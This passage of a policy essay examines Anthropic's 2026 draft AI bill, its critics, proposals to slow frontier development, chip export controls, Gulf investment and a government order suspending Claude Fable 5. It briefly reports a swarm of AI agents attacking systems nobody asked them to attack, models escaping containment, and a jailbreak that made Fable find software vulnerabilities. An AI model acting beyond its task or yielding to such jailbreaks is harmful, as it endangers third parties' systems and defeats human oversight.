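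The last row is the most awkward for Anthropic. The draft left out the framework's strongest measures, so under the rule Anthropic set out in June, it should not have preempted any state laws. It would probably also have overridden the Massachusetts reviews that Anthropic had praised, if those reviews had become law.

### The critics

Congress already had a bill to compare with the draft. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a discussion draft that would preempt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It became the FRONTIER Act in July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes a bill that sets duties according to developer size and creates uniform national standards for transparency,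 audits and incident reporting.

Hashim, who edits the AI policy publication Transformer, thinks Anthropic's draft was much weaker than FRONTIER. Unlike FRONTIER, the draft had no standards or licensing for evaluators. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". This problem is familiar wherever companies choose and pay their own inspectors. Anthropic had called it "evaluator shopping" in June and suggested random assignment as a remedy.

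Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, who said the draft made him "viscerally angry", focused his criticism on the court's role. The judge would have had to consider how a blocking order might harm the developer, its users and the public, but the draft did not mention the harm of leaving the model available. The judge also would not have deferred to Commerce or the evaluators. The two bills treated state laws mostly alike, but Anthropic's also stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that Anthropic's bill would probably make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is under existing law.

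Hashim adds that Commerce could never have set standards for evaluators or for safety itself. With state laws overridden, only another act of Congress could have tightened the rules. This design is strange for a company whose co-founder, Jack Clark, thinks AI might be fully improving itself within a year.

Hashim does credit the draft with some improvements on FRONTIER. It had good provisions on companies' security, and it dealt with models that escape containment and with automated AI research. Amodei stresses these risks most, and a company interested only in light regulation would have had little reason to add provisions on them.

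There is also a respectable case for involving the courts. The administration had already punished Anthropic over a contract dispute, and an official who can take a model off the market can also threaten to do so for political reasons. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, takes this danger seriously, but he wants the government to block a model first and the court to review the order quickly afterwards, because some AI disasters can't be undone. He notes that the government already blocks models in practice, as it did with Claude Fable 5, but in a "terrible ad hoc fashion".

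Mowshowitz has the stronger argument, and the framework supports it. In June Anthropic had suggested provisional emergency orders that would lapse if a court did not uphold them. Such orders would protect a developer from a vindictive official without leaving a dangerous model in use during litigation. Distrust of the executive can explain why Anthropic wanted a judge involved, but not why the judge should weigh only one side's harms, and it is unrelated to letting evaluators certify themselves.

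### Anthropic's replies

In Anthropic's first response, a spokesperson stood by the text, saying that the bill represented the June framework and consisted of "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

Within days, Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, gave a longer and more conciliatory answer, which Mowshowitz reproduces. Cimino said the draft translated the framework for a few congressional offices and left out some of what Anthropic wanted, partly because Amodei's ideas about slowing AI were too new. He promised to revise the preemption language so that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. He said the bar for blocking "can't be so high that the power never gets used", but defended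 a meaningful standard of proof and compared the process to emergency orders in workplace safety. Mowshowitz pointed out that workplace safety law lets the government get a temporary order without notifying the employer.

Cimino also said that since 2024 Anthropic had wanted Congress to override state AI safety laws only in return for a very strong federal standard. That is hard to reconcile with Amodei's June 2025 article, in which he offered to support overriding them in return for transparency requirements alone. Cimino's explanation of why the draft included preemption is more convincing. He said some members of Congress won't vote for a federal law that leaves states free to make their own rules.

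Amodei responded in early December, after Bullock wrote that Anthropic's leaders were good at saying sensible things about legislation and that it was time to judge the company by its actions. According to 华尔街见闻, Amodei said that his team should not have packaged the text to look like a complete bill, that its preemption clause was too broad, and that the mistakes were ultimately his responsibility. He said he had not read the draft because it was not a major effort to pass a bill. For such an effort, he said, he would have read every word twice and spent weeks in Washington, and he pointed to his work on SB 1047, when he wrote much of Anthropic's amendment letter himself. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) adds that Amodei said the team had gone beyond its intended task.

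Amodei may well be telling the truth, since a chief executive who had planned to weaken federal law in secret would probably have read the text. But his account is hard to reconcile with that of the spokesperson, who had presented the draft as something Congress should act on. It also means that Amodei, who wrote in June that Congress was at least a year behind the technology, did not read the wording his company was giving to Congress. And careless drafting should produce errors in both directions, but the errors here, on evaluators, blocking and state laws, all favoured developers.

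His post also angered people who want less regulation. It drew nearly 1.9 million views, and 华尔街见闻 reports that many commenters asked why the head of a private company was designing American law.

### Slowing down

The ideas that Cimino called too new for the draft come from *We Must Pace the Frontier*, where Amodei gave two reasons for improving models more slowly. First, AI had begun to speed up the work of building its own successors (recursive self-improvement). Second, in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that a similar swarm could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

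He wrote that he had seen little sense in a pause in 2023 because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from the extra time. Now he thought that spending an extra year or two on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. His plan started with outside evaluators inside each company, followed by common limits among companies in democratic countries, and then an attempt to reach agreement with authoritarian governments.

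In November he turned this into principles for legislation, which Lifland (2026) quotes at length in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Developers would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and every frontier developer would have to host embedded evaluators, as Anthropic had already agreed to do. The government could block internal training and use as well as public release. An agency could extend the waiting period substantially beyond the initial 60 to 90 days.

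This goes well beyond the October draft and also beyond the June framework. It would also hurt Anthropic. A waiting period, unlike a general slowdown, does the most harm to the company with the strongest new model, particularly if a rival that is only catching up doesn't have to wait.

It is less clear that the rule would achieve what Amodei wants. Lifland, whose AI Futures Project forecasts AI development, supports most of the principles but estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model and estimates a delay to superintelligence of about four months. The effect is small because researchers would keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock estimate that the 14-day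 wait Anthropic is trying voluntarily would cause a delay of 37 days. These estimates share a model and are very uncertain, but they would have to be too low by a factor of three or more for a 60-day wait to cause a delay of even one year.

### Three bills to choose from

By the start of December, Congress had three stronger bills to consider, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

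- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside the companies, make developers liable for unintended harm their models do to third parties, and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow.

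None of the bills preempts stronger state laws. In October, Anthropic had treated preemption as a concession needed to get a federal bill, but within two months the sponsors of the leading bills had stopped offering it. They may have to offer it again, since none of the bills has passed and two have no formal Republican support.

Anthropic does not appear to have endorsed any of the three. According to 凤凰网科技's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026), Amodei instead made a general promise in his December post that Anthropic would support his five November principles, with federal law serving mainly as a floor for the states, and would back bills that fit them or seek amendments.

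The SAFE AI Act fits them best. It is the only one of the three that would embed evaluators and directly address the pace of development, and its liability clause resembles what Anthropic wanted in 2024. Its main weakness is that most of its measures would take 18 months to start, and Amodei warned in September that a swarm could do enormous damage sooner than that. If Anthropic asks for an earlier start, it will be acting on its own warnings. A request to soften the liability clause, or to make Commerce go to court before blocking a model, would look more like the October draft.

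## Export controls on AI chips

Limits on chip exports mostly restrain companies other than Anthropic, unlike a safety law, which restrains Anthropic along with its rivals. American sellers need a licence to ship the most advanced AI processors, many of them designed by Nvidia, to China and some other countries, and the government can refuse the licence or attach conditions.

Chips are convenient to control because the other ingredients of AI, such as algorithms that people can email, are hard to stop at a border. A large training run needs many thousands of chips, which someone has to make, ship and house.

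In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a January 2025 essay, Amodei defended the controls and disputed the idea that chips mattered less than people had thought. Many had drawn that conclusion from R1, a model the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a week earlier, which came close to American models at a lower cost. Amodei wrote that spending more on training reliably improves a model, so that a $1 million model might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. He argued that new ideas make each level of ability cheaper, perhaps by a factor of four a year, but that companies spend the savings on smarter models and keep buying chips.

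He expected that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would need millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China could get that many chips, it might take a commanding lead by putting more of its AI to military use. If it couldn't, the United States and its allies would have such AI to themselves, at least for a while. He was not very worried about smuggling at this scale. DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, worth about $1 billion, and he thought purchases ten or a hundred times larger would be hard to hide.

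### What Anthropic asked for

Amodei's essay called for a ban on selling China the H20, an Nvidia chip that the controls still allowed. Anthropic repeated the request to the White House in March 2025, according to Export Compliance Daily's *AI Firm Calls on Trump to Tighten Chip Controls*. The H20 is worse than Nvidia's H100 for the first stage of training but very good at generating text. Text generation had become important to training because developers increasingly improve models by having them attempt huge numbers of problems and rewarding the successes. Anthropic also wanted other countries to sign anti-smuggling agreements with the US government before hosting data centres with more than 50,000 American chips.

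In April, Anthropic's *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025) asked the government to keep and tighten the Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration had published in January 2025 and which was due to take effect on 15 May. The rule sorted countries into close allies with few restrictions, adversaries with strict ones, and a large middle tier with some limits. Buyers in the middle tier could get the equivalent of 1,700 H100s, worth about $40 million, without a licence, and a smuggler could place several orders just below the limit. Anthropic wanted a lower limit and more money for enforcement, but it also proposed letting middle-tier countries with secure data centres buy more chips under government agreements.

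By June 2026 Amodei wanted the United States to expand the controls and coordinate them with its allies. He called two pending bills, MATCH and OVERWATCH, "a good first step". MATCH is meant to bring allies that make chipmaking equipment, such as the Netherlands, into line with American restrictions. OVERWATCH would stop Nvidia and other companies from selling Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Those chips are one generation ahead of anything China can now buy.

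### Nvidia's objections

Anthropic said in its April statement that smugglers had hidden processors in prosthetic baby bumps and packed others alongside live lobsters. Nvidia called these "tall tales" and accused Anthropic of trying to "manipulate regulators to capture victory in AI", as Nolan (2025) reports in *Nvidia slams Anthropic for telling ‘tall tales’*. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "national security is bigger than the interest of any single company" and that shell companies and smuggling were well documented.

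Chips smuggled with lobsters would hardly matter to a country that needs millions. Shell companies buying in bulk would be a more serious problem, but Nvidia's reply did not address them. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time, made a better argument when he told Congress that the Diffusion Rule would force American chipmakers out of much of the world and that the Chinese company Huawei was already moving in.

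Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) suggests that the controls may be speeding up Chinese AI by forcing engineers to do more with less. Amodei answered that DeepSeek's resources had not been much smaller than those of American companies, so scarcity did not explain its innovations. Three months later, Anthropic said that chip restrictions were DeepSeek's "primary constraint" and made it use two to four times as much power for similar results. It is hard to defend the controls by saying that scarcity was too mild to explain DeepSeek's success while also crediting them with its difficulties.

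Amodei's stronger reply is that American companies can also adopt DeepSeek's efficiency ideas and apply them to more chips. This argument holds as long as Chinese developers keep publishing their methods.

### What the government did

For most of this period the government moved away from Anthropic's position. On 13 May 2025, two days before the Diffusion Rule was due to take effect, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the controls, explained in its *News and Updates* that the rule would have burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by putting them in the second tier.

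The administration halted H20 sales to China in April 2025 but allowed them again three months later, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. Anthropic objected in a statement that otherwise praised much of the White House's new AI plan. The company said no Chinese-made chip matched the H20's memory bandwidth, which limits how much computing a model can do while working on an answer. It also doubted that selling American chips would distract China from developing its own.

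In December 2025 Trump went further and agreed to let China buy the more powerful H200 in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government. Officials would now judge licence applications case by case instead of applying a presumption of denial, according to the law firm Pillsbury. But in July 2026 a Commerce official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

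Policy began to move back toward Anthropic's position in late 2026. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November addresses Chinese companies' remote use of American chips through data centres in other countries. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that data centres and exporters must now check who owns their customers. Sales of advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need new licences because the department sees a higher risk that buyers there will pass the chips on. This is close to what Anthropic said about smuggling in 2025.

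Congress may go further within weeks. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that congressional leaders have agreed to put three chip bills, including OVERWATCH, into the annual defence bill, and that the last senator whose approval they needed gave it on 3 December. For now, China can still buy H200s case by case, and no statute prevents a president from allowing Blackwell sales as well.

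Anthropic probably contributed only a little to this change. Many members of Congress who worry about China's military wanted tighter controls regardless of what Anthropic thought.

### What the position cost Anthropic

Anthropic took some risk in quarrelling publicly with Nvidia, whose chips it needed. Anthropic also trains models on chips from Amazon and Google, which reduced the risk, and the risk had passed by November 2025, when Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic.

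The political damage is harder to measure. Anthropic was contradicting the president's policy on chips, but its worst fights with the administration were about military uses of Claude and state AI laws, so nobody outside the White House can say how much the chip dispute added to the conflict.

Despite these costs, the controls help Anthropic commercially. They hold back Chinese competitors and leave more chips for American buyers. The government evidently thought the effect on supply was real, since it made H200 exporters show that sales to China would not reduce the supply for US customers. A company trying to avoid competition would ask for much the same rules, though Amodei wrote that the controls are not "a way to duck the competition".

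The Diffusion Rule controlled exports of chips and of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and the controls on weights would have applied to Anthropic directly. Anthropic wanted to keep the rule anyway, which counts slightly in its favour. The burden would have been modest, since a developer worried about theft already has reasons to restrict where its weights go.

### Does a lead make AI safer?

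In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argued that denying chips to autocracies would give democracies a buffer of a few years that they could use to build AI more carefully. His September plan for slowing down needs such a buffer, because companies in democratic countries can accept common limits only while Chinese developers are too far behind to overtake them.

In January 2025 Amodei estimated that DeepSeek's model was close to American models that were 7 to 10 months older, and by September 2026 he wanted perhaps an extra year or two for alignment. A lead of under a year is too short to allow that, so either the controls have to widen the lead or China has to slow down too. Amodei's requests for tighter controls are therefore consistent with his safety argument, but the argument depends on a policy that the US government has mostly declined to adopt.

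A country can also use its lead to get further ahead. Amodei wrote in 2025 that because AI can help make smarter AI, the United States and its allies might turn a temporary advantage into a "commanding and long-lasting lead". A policymaker who believed this would have wanted to speed up, but in September 2026 Amodei cited AI's ability to help make smarter AI as a reason to slow down.

The main trouble with presenting AI as a contest with China is that if the country that gets there first wins for good, any domestic rule that delays development by a few months looks reckless, including the rules Anthropic wants. Anthropic itself used this argument about SB 1047 in 2024. The framing also affects China, because a government that expects to be shut out permanently has more reason to hurry and less reason to accept limits. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow,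 2026) reports that China has objected to the bills in Congress.

Amodei proposes a coalition of democracies that share chips with each other and deny them to outsiders. More countries could join as they met its standards, and ideally the whole world eventually would. The prospect of joining would give China something to gain from an agreement, but only if China believed the offer. Amodei's other stated purpose for the coalition, to "contain and outcompete" repressive regimes, makes China less likely to believe it.

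Export controls on chips are easier to defend than Anthropic's rhetoric about them. Restricting chips limits the number of developers at the frontier, so fewer parties would have to join any agreement to slow down. That is a good reason to support the controls even for someone who does not want either the United States or China to win. Anthropic could have made that argument without promising a commanding lead.

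### Money from the Gulf

Anthropic argues for the controls on the grounds that authoritarian governments should not gain power over advanced AI. But in July 2025 WIRED published parts of a leaked message in which Amodei told staff that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, and admitted that this would probably enrich dictators. The Qatar Investment Authority joined Anthropic's funding round that September, and MGX, an investment firm backed by Abu Dhabi, helped lead the $30 billion round of February 2026, according to the company's announcements.

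Amodei distinguished between taking a government's money and giving it control of chips. He still opposed building the largest training clusters in the Gulf, and he wanted investors with a purely financial stake. The distinction is real, so Anthropic did not contradict its position on exports. But he acknowledged that the hope of further investment could give such investors some soft power over the company.

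His reason for taking the money is more damaging to the race to the top claim. He wrote that Anthropic had failed to stop the industry from turning to the Gulf, and that it would be at a disadvantage if it alone stayed away. Seven months later, Kaplan defended the end of the pause pledge in much the same way. In both cases Anthropic held a stricter standard than its rivals and moved towards theirs when they didn't follow.

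The soft power that comes with investment may still affect Anthropic's advocacy. In July 2026 the Commerce Department let the UAE government and approved companies receive advanced AI chips without a licence, under an agreement between the two countries. Anthropic had asked for agreements of this kind in 2025, though as a way to prevent smuggling. If Anthropic decides the terms are too loose, objecting will mean criticising a policy that benefits the home country of one of its investors.

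### The order against Fable and Mythos

On 12 June 2026, the government used export controls on Anthropic itself. Three days after the company released Claude Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5, the Commerce Department ordered it to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationalities in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the order the first known use of export control powers of its kind. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government had not published the order.

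The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had used a "jailbreak" (a way around the model's safeguards) to make Fable identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company's tests showed that several weaker models could find the same flaws. The company trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also stops harmless requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick publicly confirmed this.

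The US government's order to suspend access to Fable 5 tested whether Anthropic meant its recent statement that the government should be able to block unsafe models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) repeats that view but says the power should come from a statute and a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The company complied but argued that applying the same standard to everyone would halt all new releases.

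The Diffusion Rule and the June order differed in procedure. The rule was a published regulation on which anyone could comment, as Anthropic did. The order was an unpublished letter that took effect at once and, by Anthropic's account, gave no specific details of the government's concern. Anthropic may therefore have had a reason other than self-interest for supporting export controls when the burden fell on Nvidia but objecting to the process when it fell on Anthropic.

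Anthropic also deserves credit for continuing to ask for binding rules after losing its best models for more than two weeks. When the controls ended, it promised the government earlier access to new models and asked for strong regulation that applied equally to all frontier developers. Bove points out that the company was preparing to sell shares and had good reason to make peace with the administration, which may explain the promise better than it explains the request for regulation.

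The experience may also have made Anthropic warier of officials who can act alone, which would help explain why its October draft bill gives the courts a role. If Anthropic's account of the evidence is right, the June order would have failed the bill's test of imminent danger.
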